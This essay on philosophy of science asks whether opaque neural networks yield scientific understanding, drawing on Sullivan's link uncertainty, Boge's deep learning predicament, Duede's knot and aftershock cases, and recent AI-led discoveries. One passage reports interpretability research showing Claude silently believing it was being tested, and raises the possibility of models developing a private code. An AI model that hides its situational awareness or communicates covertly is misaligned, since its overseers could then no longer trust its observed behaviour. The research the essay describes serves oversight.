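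Schelling used real coins for his model of segregation, and programmers have since implemented it in many ways. Sullivan points out that their choice of programming language doesn't affect what people learn about segregation. It also doesn't matter that nobody can predict which coins will move, even if chance decides the order, because the explanation concerns the overall pattern. She accepts that such details would matter if they changed the result.

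Schelling's model shows that individual preferences alone could produce segregation. This is a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about. A how-actually explanation of segregation in a particular city would also need evidence that people there move for this reason. According to Sullivan, there was no such evidence when Schelling introduced the model, and W. A. V. Clark provided a limited amount in 1991 and 1992. If institutional racism turned out to have caused the segregation in every segregated city, the model would not explain any of these cases, however well people understood it.

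### What can stay hidden

Sullivan calls part of a program an implementation black box if people do not know how it carries out its task. Suppose a climate model has to calculate factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. One program might count down from 4 to 1 before it multiplies anything, while another keeps a running product of 1, 2, 6 and 24. A climate scientist who knows that the program calculates factorials correctly does not need to know which method it uses.

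Sullivan accepts that opacity prevents explanation when we know only a model's inputs and outputs. If all we knew about Schelling's model was that scattered dots go in and clustered dots come out, we could not use it to explain segregation. In her view, neural networks are less opaque than this. Their developers know how the networks were trained and tested, and can use saliency maps to detect when a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

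In numbered steps, her argument is:

1. People come to understand a phenomenon through a model by using the model to answer questions about it, such as how segregation could arise or why it does arise.
2. Knowing more about how a program implements Schelling's model does not improve the answers, while evidence about real preferences does.
3. Implementation black boxes therefore do not in themselves prevent understanding, unless people know only a model's inputs and outputs.
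4. People know more than this about deep neural networks.
5. Three particular networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding.
6. The three differ in how much evidence connects them to their targets, and those with more evidence provide more understanding.
7. So link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is what mainly limits understanding through neural networks.

Steps 5 and 6 resemble a controlled experiment. If opacity is the same in all three cases, it cannot explain why they differ. But as the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart point out, showing that link uncertainty matters does not show that opacity doesn't matter. Three plants in the same dim room will grow at different rates if one gets more water, yet all three might grow faster in the sun.

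### From medical records to dating photographs

Researchers at Mount Sinai built Deep Patient, a network that condenses a patient's medical records into a description used to predict disease. They trained it on more than 700,000 patients and analysed its predictions for 76,214 patients, each with at least ten records between 1980 and 2013 and a new diagnosis in 2014. The predictions covered 78 conditions, including severe diabetes, several cancers and schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. One of the researchers, Joel Dudley, said they could build such models but did not know how the models work.

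For Sullivan, Deep Patient provides how-possibly explanations. It shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from past records, but not why anyone develops it. It also did surprisingly badly at predicting diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests a patient has had does not help predict who will develop it. Sullivan infers that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which are only a proxy for disease.

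Sullivan's second example is a network that distinguishes photographs of melanomas from those of healthy moles. Andre Esteva and colleagues reported in 2017 that it did this better than dermatologists. Doctors already decide whether to remove a mole for testing largely by how it looks, and much research supports this practice. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help doctors understand and explain why a certain mole needs attention. Its training images showed mostly white skin, so it is unreliable for people with other skin colors, but she regards this as a limit on the scope of the understanding it provides.

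Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained the remaining network to infer sexual orientation from photographs of white Americans on dating websites. Given five photographs of a gay person and five of a straight person, it could tell which was which 91 percent of the time for men and 83 percent for women. Guessing would score 50 percent on this measure, which is also the one used for the particle physics networks. These scores are not the share of individuals the network would classify correctly in the general population.

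Wang and Kosinski took the result as support for the theory that hormone levels before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan thinks very little connects the network to this theory. The network relied partly on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which hormones in the womb do not determine. The data also represented orientation as fixed and binary, and openly gay users of dating sites may not be representative of gay people in general. She also cites independent evidence against the theory.

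### Are the three equally opaque?

Sullivan's argument is strong on how-opacity. The three networks probably have about the same amount of it. Nobody can retrace how training produced the weights in any of them, and a full account of that process would not tell a doctor whether moles of a certain shape are dangerous.

It is harder to treat the three networks as equally what-opaque. A network that receives only close-up photographs of moles can use only what such photographs show, so even before examining it, people know roughly what kind of features it must have learned. Deep Patient's records cover diagnoses, tests and many other parts of a medical history, so it could have learned many more kinds of features. People know something specific about the face network's features because they found that it relied on grooming.

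Sullivan judges the links using this kind of knowledge about which features the networks use. She doubts Deep Patient because it seems to rely on doctors' decisions, and one of her main reasons for doubting the face network is that it relies on grooming. Her confidence in the melanoma network likewise depends on the assumption that it uses the appearance of the mole.

That assumption can be wrong for such a network. Hegazy, in *Deep Learning Interpretability*, describes a skin-cancer classifier, reported in 2018, that matched dermatologists but had learned to associate rulers with cancer. Clinicians often place a ruler beside a suspicious mole to measure it, so rulers were more common in pictures of serious cases. Dermatology has plenty of evidence linking a mole's appearance to melanoma, but none that a ruler makes a mole dangerous. Whether this background knowledge supports a classifier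 therefore depends on what the classifier has learned.

Her exception for models with known inputs and outputs supports the same conclusion. People who saw only the scattered and the clustered dots would not know that each coin's move depends on its neighbours. That rule corresponds to a feature in a neural network. Someone who knows that researchers trained Deep Patient by gradient descent, but not which features it uses, knows something about the method but nothing comparable to the rule about neighbours.

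Sullivan anticipates the related worry that knowledge of how networks learn is too general to help with any particular phenomenon. She answers that Schelling's mechanism is also general, since it applies to any kind of clustering. However, his mechanism describes how clusters form, while gradient descent describes how weights change, which is unrelated to how people fall ill. She accepts that citing gradient descent would not explain why certain signs go with a disease.

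### Looking for evidence without knowing the features

Researchers can gather some evidence for a link without knowing which features a model uses. For example, if Deep Patient also predicted well at other hospitals, this would show that its success did not depend on some peculiarity of Mount Sinai's records.

To explain a disease, researchers need a more specific claim to test. Sullivan suggests that they could follow up Deep Patient with further statistical models, clinical trials or studies that track patients for years. Suppose a trial shows that lowering the level of a substance in the blood prevents a disease. The trial helps to explain the disease, but the network adds nothing to that explanation if nobody knows whether it uses that substance.

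Sullivan considers the objection that the evidence might make the model unnecessary. She replies that Schelling's model still explains why a population with certain preferences is likely to become segregated, even after others have confirmed that people have those preferences. This works because anyone can see that preferences determine how the coins move, whereas with a network someone would first have to find out what plays that role.

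The evidence can also come from outside the network. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) discusses a network that researchers trained on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They hoped to let low-risk patients recover at home. A human-readable, rule-based model trained on the same data rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients rarely died because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network.

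As far as Sullivan knows, nobody applied an interpretability method to the network itself. The researchers reduced its what-opacity by studying a second model, without reducing its how-opacity. Their conclusion about the network was only probable, since two models can learn different features from the same data, as the lamp networks show. But it was enough to identify the danger, because they also knew how hospitals treat asthma.

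### Does an explanation require more?

Räz and Beisbart agree that link uncertainty limits understanding but deny that current knowledge of how networks work is good enough. They begin with the comparison to factorials. A short rule gives the factorial of any whole number, but there is no such rule for recognising handwritten digits, even in small pictures of 28 by 28 black-or-white pixels. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) such pictures, and people know the right answer for only a tiny fraction of them. People also lack a short description of the function that the trained network computes.

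In the lamp example with ordinary switches, the sum network and the difference network both implement a function we know completely, so a person who wants to predict the lamp does not need to know which one is running. With dimmers, we do not know the right function, and the networks disagree. The comparison to factorials therefore works only when people already know the right outputs.

They also doubt that saliency maps tell people as much as Sullivan thinks. A map shows how small changes to one picture would affect the output, and the map for another picture that looks almost the same may be quite different. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a good method should give different results when the network's weights or training labels are scrambled. Some widely used methods failed these tests.

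Räz and Beisbart's main objection is that Sullivan's claim depends on what she means by "understanding". To support the claim, she points to accurate predictions, how-possibly explanations and useful leads for further research. Räz and Beisbart accept that people can get all these from networks they barely understand, but think that explanatory understanding requires something close to a how-actually explanation. They also question whether Deep Patient provides even a how-possibly explanation of disease. Being able to predict schizophrenia from records does not explain how schizophrenia could come about.

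Unlike Schelling's model, which describes a process that could lead people to live apart, the statement that "the records make prediction possible" describes no process in the patient. To get a how-possibly explanation from Deep Patient, someone would have to identify a feature and suggest how it might contribute to the disease.

Räz and Beisbart argue that a how-actually explanation requires knowing why a network succeeds, and that in general people don't know this. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, and the networks still learned the training examples. Such networks can evidently memorise their data, yet they do well on new cases when trained with the real labels. Existing theory could not explain the difference, and Räz and Beisbart found that later work had explained it mainly for simplified models.

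Räz and Beisbart suggest that better theory would help to rule out networks that succeed for the wrong reasons. A network proven to make few errors on new cases would probably not be relying on accidental correlations. They also refer to the work on pneumonia, but such a proof might not have helped there. New patients with asthma at the same hospitals would also have received intensive care and survived, so the network could have predicted their survival correctly. The mistake would have been to conclude that these patients could safely stay at home. The researchers needed to know that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and why.

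Räz and Beisbart are right that understanding the phenomenon can require knowing more about the model, but in the pneumonia case the knowledge that mattered was about the model's features rather than about how networks learn in general. They add that link uncertainty and a lack of understanding of the model are not independent, since reducing one often reduces the other. People who knew about asthma learned something about both the model and its link to the phenomenon.

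Sullivan gives a partial answer in her discussion of the same case, where she writes that understanding depends on a network's higher-level features and outside evidence about them, not on its inner details. She thinks people can learn what they need to know about these features from interpretability methods. So her view allows much how-opacity but requires removing at least some what-opacity. The disagreement is then partly about whether the available methods are good enough, and the failures Adebayo and colleagues found are a reason for caution.

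### Ink, layout and the purpose of a map

Shech and Tamir argue in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* (2023) that analysing a network's hidden layers directly can improve understanding of the network's target. They also distinguish two ways a detail can be irrelevant. Sullivan replied in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), which appeared in the same book as the first version of Shech and Tamir's chapter.

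By her account, they compare some details of a program to the colour of the ink on a map, which never matters to a traveller. Other details are like the map's layout, where a mistake can lead the traveller astray. They use the term "functionally approximate irrelevance" for cases in which people can safely ignore details of this second kind.

Swapping the two hidden units in the sum network, along with their weights, is like changing the ink, because every output stays the same. Replacing the sum network with the difference network is more like changing the layout, a change people can safely ignore only as long as the lamp has ordinary switches.

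Sullivan denies that there is a difference in kind. Whether a detail matters depends on what someone wants to understand, and even the choice of programming language can matter to an engineer who wants to know why a system fails in use. She holds that people need to know what a program is meant to achieve but can often ignore how it does so. For example, a program that draws a map of the New York subway must connect the stations correctly, but it can work out the connections in many ways.

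She acknowledges that where this line falls depends on the level of description, since a goal for one part of a program is a means for the whole. Similarly, someone who wants only to predict the lamp's brightness can treat adding the two settings as a means and ignore it, but someone who wants to know what the brightness depends on needs that detail. So calling a detail "implementation" does not settle whether people can do without it.

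Shech and Tamir also divide link failures into empirical ones, where a network lacks an empirical connection to its target, and representational ones, where its data represent the target badly. Sullivan largely accepts this division and applies it to the pneumonia case. The connection between asthma and survival was real, but the data represented patients in hospital, while the doctors wanted to know who would be safe at home. More records from the same hospitals would not have solved this problem.

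Shech and Tamir disagree with Sullivan most about what people are supposed to understand through a network. They propose that people should understand how the features in the data relate to each other, and they consider it inappropriate to expect a network to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan objects that scientists use relationships in data to understand the world. In her view, a network can suggest an explanation, which other research then has to support.

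The two positions are closer on causes than this makes them seem, since neither relies on a network to establish causes on its own. They differ more on the value of looking inside the network. Lu and colleagues' experiments with charge in protein models show what this can achieve, but the researchers could judge whether the effect made sense only because biologists already knew the role of charge in natural hairpins.

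### Jensen on missing mechanisms

In a March 2026 article in *Synthese*, Jensen argues that Sullivan compares networks with the wrong kind of model. Schelling began with a mechanism and had little evidence that it operated in any real city, whereas researchers who train a network begin with data about the target and get a prediction without a mechanism.

Jensen therefore regards networks as phenomenological models, which capture observed patterns without describing what causes them. Rydberg's formula for the light from hydrogen was such a model before Bohr explained it. According to Jensen, what holds back understanding is mechanism uncertainty, or not knowing the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies a network has found. She also thinks Sullivan generally exaggerates how much networks explain.

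Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, compare networks with phenomenological models for a different purpose. They argue that people can build a network mostly without relying on the theory of the field where they use it, although theory still has some weak influence. This fits Jensen's description, because if nobody uses a theory of a disease to build a network, there is no reason to expect the network to contain a mechanism for it.

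Good predictions do not reveal the mechanism either. *Position*, a position paper on machine learning in science, argues that many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships in the observed data. In the stairwell, for example, the "exclusive or" pattern could come from two wires between the switches or from an electronic controller that reads each switch separately. Both would give the same results, however often someone recorded the switches and the lamp.

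Suppose the stairwell has dimmers, and tests show that the real lamp's brightness follows the total of the two settings exactly as in the sum network. We would then know which feature the network uses and have evidence that the lamp depends on it. We still would not know how the lamp's circuit works, and Jensen's term describes this remaining ignorance well.

Sullivan could reply that mechanism uncertainty is one kind of link uncertainty. By her definition, the evidence has to connect the causes or dependencies in a model to those in the target. If someone asks about causes, the missing evidence is evidence about causes.

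The separate term "mechanism uncertainty" is still useful, because the two problems can need different remedies. Data from more hospitals can show whether a pattern holds for other patients, but finding the mechanism usually takes experiments or knowledge of biology. Mechanism uncertainty cannot replace link uncertainty altogether, though Jensen proposes that it should, because in the cases of the rulers, the dating photographs and the mostly white skin, it is doubtful whether the pattern in the data holds for the target at all.

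### When a mistake would do harm

In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan divides the problem of opacity in two. The external problem is to connect the model's data and the dependencies it has found to the target, which means reducing link uncertainty. The internal problem, which covers questions about the model's features, is to find out what the model's output depends on and to check that the answer is true of the model.

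Scientists build dependencies into a traditional model on purpose, but they have to extract them from a network after training. Sullivan writes that a model is acceptable only if people can extract dependencies from it and compare them with the target. Sullivan thus comes close to conceding that people cannot establish the relevant link without reducing what-opacity.

The face network is again her example. To support the hormone theory, its output would have to depend on the shape of the face. Using saliency maps, Wang and Kosinski found that the network relied heavily on superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle. This knowledge of the network was enough to show that it was a poor test of the theory, before anyone looked for evidence about hormones.

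Sullivan argues that both problems become more demanding when inductive risk is higher. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s that scientists should consider the social consequences of such errors. People have used theories that character can be read from faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world. Scientists therefore need stronger evidence about the face network's link to its target than they would for a less dangerous model.

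It also needs a more detailed and reliable account of its features than, for example, a network that reads handwritten digits does. If a better interpretability method takes much more computing power, Sullivan thinks researchers should still use it when the stakes are high.

The risk can also affect the choice of data. Emma Pierson and colleagues studied racial bias in US police stops using officers' records of each driver's perceived race. They suggested that asking drivers their race, or having someone else judge it from their licence photographs, might reduce errors. A study that wrongly found no bias could delay reforms, so Sullivan argues that social values bear on which data are good enough, even when the question is the same.

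Sullivan makes the stronger claim that the stakes affect whether a person understands something. In one of her examples, Zoe urgently needs an apartment and knows that recommendation systems can be biased by nationality. Thijs has at least six months to find one and does not know about this bias. A housing website tells both that it chose their listings because of "users like you". Sullivan holds that to understand why she sees her listings, Zoe needs to know more about how the system groups its users than Thijs needs to know to understand why he sees his.

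But Zoe and Thijs are also asking different questions. She wants to know whether her nationality affected the results. If he wanted to know this too, he would need the same information as she does, even with six months to spare. The example shows that people with more at stake often have more to find out, but not that the same answer gives less understanding when more depends on it. There can be a case for demanding better evidence without this stronger claim, since a researcher can have good reason to check an answer twice even if it was right the first time.

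### Link uncertainty and what-opacity compared

Link uncertainty and what-opacity differ in what is missing and where someone would have to look for it.

| | What-opacity | Link uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Knowledge of which features of the data drive a network's success | Evidence that the causes or dependencies in a model are also at work in the target system |
| What it is relative to | What a person knows | The available evidence and the question someone asks |
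| Which models can have it | Models that have learned from data | Any model of a target system, including Schelling's |
| How to reduce it | Study the model, its data or similar models | Study the target system |
| In the lamp example | Not knowing whether the network uses the total or the distance | Lacking evidence that the real lamp depends on the feature the network uses |

Schelling's model shows that link uncertainty can exist without what-opacity. Anyone could read its rule, which was not learned from data, but for years there was no evidence that the rule described real cities.

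A model can have what-opacity without much link uncertainty for some questions but not for others. Suppose Deep Patient predicted schizophrenia equally well at 50 other hospitals. This would be strong evidence that medical records contain information about who will develop schizophrenia, even if nobody knew what the information was. But it would not support any particular explanation of why people develop it, because researchers cannot test whether a feature matters in patients until they have at least a guess at what the feature is.

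What-opacity therefore creates link uncertainty whenever someone wants to use what a network has learned to explain why something happens. How-opacity does not, because a researcher can test a feature in patients without knowing how training led the network to use it. What-opacity is a gap in the second of Boge's three steps, establishing what the trained model represents. Link uncertainty can also come from the third step, connecting what the model represents to mechanisms in the world.

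How much someone needs to know about the features also depends on their question. To justify a biopsy, a doctor may need to know only that the melanoma network responds to the mole and not to a ruler. A biologist who wants to know why some moles become cancerous would have to find out which property of the mole the network responds to, and then study the cells.

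## Whether opaque models lead to discoveries nobody can explain

A biologist who wants to explain what a melanoma network has found first has to describe it. Boge thinks that scientists may sometimes fail even at this, because a network can pick up something for which they have no concept. He predicts unprecedented gaps between discovery and explanation. These gaps, together with the success of neural networks on very large data sets, make up what he calls the deep learning predicament. In his view a gap is especially likely when four conditions hold at once:

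1. Scientists are exploring, with little theory to guide them.
2. They use an unsupervised network, which learns from unlabelled data.
3. The network leads them to something unexpected.
4. Nobody can understand it without radically new concepts.

Boge uses "discovery" to mean finding a phenomenon, such as a new particle, rather than its cause. A content-free model doesn't provide an explanation, so scientists have to work through his three steps with the concepts they already have. If the right concept doesn't exist yet, they are likely to misread what the network has learned.

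This problem hardly arose in the studies of particle collisions and proteins. Physicists had simulated the collisions and biologists had measured the protein structures, so they had a good idea of what a network might find.

### Anomalies without a name

Boge's main scenario involves an autoencoder, a network that typically squeezes its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. It needs no labels because its target output is the input itself. Suppose people always set the two dimmers in the stairwell to the same level. An autoencoder could store the average of the two settings and use it to rebuild both. It would rebuild (0.3, 0.3) exactly. If given (0.9, 0.1), it would store 0.5 and return (0.5, 0.5), with a total squared error of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

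A large error marks a case as an anomaly. But (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give the same error, so the score alone doesn't show which dimmer is higher, let alone whether one is broken or someone chose to keep the landing dark.

In 2020 Marco Farina and colleagues tried this on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of a collision. They trained autoencoders on jets from ordinary quarks and gluons, and found that the error picked out jets from top quarks and from hypothetical particles called gluinos. A network trained on simulations might learn quirks of the simulation. But Farina and colleagues found that the method still worked when the training data contained some anomalies, as long as there weren't too many, so physicists could train an autoencoder directly on unlabelled real collisions instead.

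Labels matter because they come with an explanation. When physicists train a network on simulated Higgs decays labelled "signal", the labels come from a theory of the Higgs boson, so the physicists know which hypothesis an excess of signal-like collisions in real data would support. An autoencoder trained only on known background leaves the anomalies unexplained, although its users still understand the background. Without any labels, users may not have an explanation for the ordinary cases either.

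Physicists could still adjust existing proposals for new particles until one fitted, or check whether they had misunderstood the background. Boge worries about what happens if both fail. When physicists discovered the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that no theory had predicted, Isidor Rabi asked "Who ordered that?" Michael Faraday took two decades to develop his concept of magnetic lines of force.

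These precedents show that scientists sometimes need new concepts, but also that long gaps between discovery and explanation occurred without neural networks. A network adds the problem that nobody may know which feature made it flag a collision, but the collision is still on record. In the dimmer example, anyone who looks at the flagged case can see that the settings differ. Seeing the difference is much harder with hundreds of measurements per collision, but physicists can study the flagged collisions with every other method they have.

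Boge does not claim that scientists will struggle only under his four conditions, or that they are bound to fail when all four hold, since someone may have the right idea, as happened with quantum theory. The predicament he predicts depends on what scientists can explain with the concepts they have at the time, so it can arise even if an explanation is possible. By contrast, in work with Paul Grünke, Boge calls a process fundamentally opaque if no one can know all its relevant elements, and they conclude that this can occur without AI.

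### Knots and aftershocks

Duede thinks philosophers are too pessimistic about opacity because they overlook how scientists use networks. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, in which they support it. Opacity is a problem when scientists present a network's output as a finding in its own right, as with predicted protein structures. If the output only suggests where to look, and researchers justify the resulting claim by other means, he considers the opacity harmless.

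One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Alex Davies and colleagues suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to its signature, a whole number that mathematicians calculate by algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They then calculated how sensitive the network's error was to each measurement, and three stood out. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. After they found counterexamples to their first version, they corrected it and proved that

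|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume × (injectivity radius)⁻³

for every hyperbolic knot, a large class of knots, with the same constant c. The volume measures the space around the knot, and the injectivity radius is small if that space is very narrow somewhere. So twice the signature stays close to the slope unless the space is large or narrow. The proof doesn't mention the network, and would be just as good if the idea had come from a dream.

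The other case concerns earthquake aftershocks. The best theory of where they occur scored 0.583 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network that scored 0.85, and its map of likely aftershocks looked quite unlike the theory's. They compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in those predictions. Duede stresses that nobody needs to know whether the network represents these quantities, because geophysicists can test an improved theory directly.

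The network may also have contained less to discover than its size suggested. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its score with a model that had only two parameters.

Duede's cases show that scientists can justify a claim without understanding the network that led them to it. Boge asks instead whether scientists can explain what the network found. Duede's cases don't meet Boge's conditions, because both networks had labels with clear meanings and the researchers searched among quantities that already had names.

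They also don't show that what-opacity is harmless in discovery. The mathematicians needed to know which three measurements mattered before they could define the slope. Duede replies that they could have found these without looking inside the network, by trying different combinations of inputs. That is true, but they would still have been learning which features the predictions depended on. They could ignore how training had produced the network and how its hidden layers did the calculation.

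### Proofs too long to read

Opaque machines should worry mathematicians least, because mathematicians can check a result wherever it came from. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) ask whether a computer's report that a theorem is true can give people a priori knowledge, which rests on reason rather than experiment.

They start with the four-colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed its proof with a program that took over a month to check 1,834 basic cases. Nobody could check all of the program's work by hand, so some philosophers concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental.

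Duede and Davey disagree. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, they compare the program to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a step earlier can rely on her memory without first testing it, unless she learns that it is failing. Appel and Haken could likewise rely on their program because it did what they would have done themselves, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which case it was checking and how.

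This doesn't carry over to a neural network. If a network with a perfect record classified all 1,834 cases as colourable, mathematicians would have strong evidence for the theorem. But that evidence would rest on the network's track record, since nobody would know what reasoning, if any, the network had carried out.

People can get around a model's opacity by checking its output. A cap set is a collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one. In a 2023 study, a language model wrote programs to generate cap sets, another program scored them, and the researchers fed good ones back to the model to improve. This produced a cap set of 512 strings for n = 8, where the previous record was 496. For any two strings, only one other string would complete a forbidden trio,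 so checking the set means confirming that this string is absent for each of the 130,816 pairs, which is tedious but straightforward.

Duede and Davey propose using a second program to check proofs that are too long for people to check. The program would check each step as a person would. People could then know that the theorem is true even though the machine that wrote the proof is opaque and nobody can read the proof.

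This has since happened. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof. Programmers have written versions of the checker's core in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

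A person reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months to read the proof. Mathematicians know exactly what Claude proved and that it is true, but not why it is true. Mathematics has no causal mechanisms, but not knowing why a theorem is true is the closest equivalent to not knowing a mechanism. The proof's opacity resembles the kind Humphreys found in simulations, where a person can inspect any step but there are too many to follow. It isn't what-opacity, because the proof is written out in full rather than hidden in the network's weights.

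### A refutation that people could simplify

A result from October 2026 about the problem 3-SAT turned out differently. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, where each condition has up to three parts, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than 0.

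OpenAI's AI refuted this with an algorithm that takes fewer steps. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes it as counting all the solutions in subexponential time, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were √n, for example, going from 100 to 400 variables would double it from 10 to 20, rather than quadruple it. OpenAI also released a Lean proof that refutes the hypothesis, although Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it establishes a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the written paper does.

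Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In this case, people could check the result and work out for themselves why it held. But Russell Impagliazzo, one of the hypothesis's originators, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thought process, which he thinks is often more valuable than the solution.

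So people understand this result but don't know how the model found it. Impagliazzo wanted to know how the trained model got from the problem to the idea. Knowing this could help people with the next problem, but they didn't need it to understand the algorithm. Boge's how-opacity is slightly different, because it concerns how training shaped the network.

Understanding a result may take separate work even when its proof is certain. UA.News reports that a mathematical panel set up by OpenAI recommended publishing AI results with Lean proofs and funding experts to analyse them.

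### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess allows a more direct test of whether people can acquire a network's unfamiliar concepts. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without copying human games. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in its internal numbers. They compared the numbers along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along a worse line, and searched for a direction that separated the two. If the good line gave (3, 1, 5) and the bad one (3, 1, 2), the third number alone would separate them. They kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

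Four top grandmasters then solved chess positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

People did not know what AlphaZero had learned. The rules of chess are known to everyone, so there was no unknown mechanism in nature to explain. The grandmasters reduced this what-opacity by learning to recognise when an idea applied, without a verbal definition of it.

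The study had only four players, and practice may explain part of their improvement. The selection of concepts matters more for Boge's prediction, because the researchers kept only those that a weaker program could learn from examples and may have excluded the ones hardest for people. The study shows that some concepts from outside human play can be taught, but it does not estimate how many cannot.

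Boge also relied on the premise that networks cannot describe in words the concepts behind the features they discover. That premise was reasonable when he wrote, before today's language models, but is now out of date. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns the original model's internal numbers into text, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. The texts became more informative during training, although they weren't directly rewarded for being readable or true. They showed, for example, that Claude sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested, which the researchers confirmed by other methods.

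A text that allows accurate reconstruction may still be an incorrect description, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The method also starts with a model that can already produce language, which an autoencoder for particle jets cannot. And a description in existing words may not be enough if physicists need a new theory to understand it. People can define new concepts with old words, as the mathematicians did with the slope, but someone has to notice that the definition is worth having. Boge's premise does not hold for networks in general, but his concern about radically new concepts remains.

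### An enzyme system with no known job

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the company gave AI agents one task, which was to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for 21.5 hours without human input and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

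One report described a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a series of 3 to 21 DNA repeats beside it. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the new system ART. Its scientists found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of separate short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active, or that it worked on these RNAs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), which the company updated in late October, still lists the function as unknown.

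People know a fair amount about how Claude found ART. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report from the session transcripts that an agent read the DNA directly and noticed the unusual repeats. They attribute this to particular internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. The finding itself is also clear, since anyone can look at the repeats. The mechanism in nature remains unknown, and Jensen's term "mechanism uncertainty" fits this well. Further study of Claude would not show what the enzyme does in a virus.

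Outside experts identified the same difficulty. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but said they gave no picture of the mechanism. TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR* reports Bonnie Berger of MIT's point that scientists often find interesting patterns in sequences and that the real bottleneck is working out their function. It adds that CRISPR took about twenty years to understand after its discovery in 1987. A gap of a few months therefore has ample precedent.

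The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says his unpublished research at the University of Copenhagen describes essentially the same finding, and that his group had it in 2022. If he is right, people could recognise ART with the concepts they already had.

None of the later cases meets all four of Boge's conditions either. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis long before AI settled them, and biologists can describe ART in familiar terms. AlphaZero comes closest, since it learned without human examples and some of its ideas were apparently new to people, but people could learn the concepts in the study. Boge's prediction is therefore still untested. An anomaly in collider data would test it if the anomaly kept appearing in new collisions, fit no proposed particle, and physicists could not attribute it to the background or the detector.

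## What counts as explaining an AI system

A request to explain an AI system can mean several things. Suppose a hospital asks for an explanation of a skin-cancer classifier that has learned to associate rulers with cancer. One engineer replies that the training photographs of cancers contained more rulers. Another traces how some hidden units respond to evenly spaced marks and how later layers turn this response into a higher score. A third reports that adding a ruler to a photograph raises the score. A dermatologist points out that clinicians measure the moles that already worry them. All four answers could be right, and none makes the others unnecessary.

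### Four questions

The hospital might be asking how training produced the classifier, how the classifier computes an output, what it has learned, or why that holds in the world.

| Question | What is to be explained | Methods | What would show an answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did training produce it? | The final weights, or an ability that appeared during training | Training-data influence; training again with other data or settings | Training without the supposed cause gives the same result |
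| How does it compute this output? | The steps from an input to an output | Circuit analysis | Altering a supposed step does not change the output as expected |
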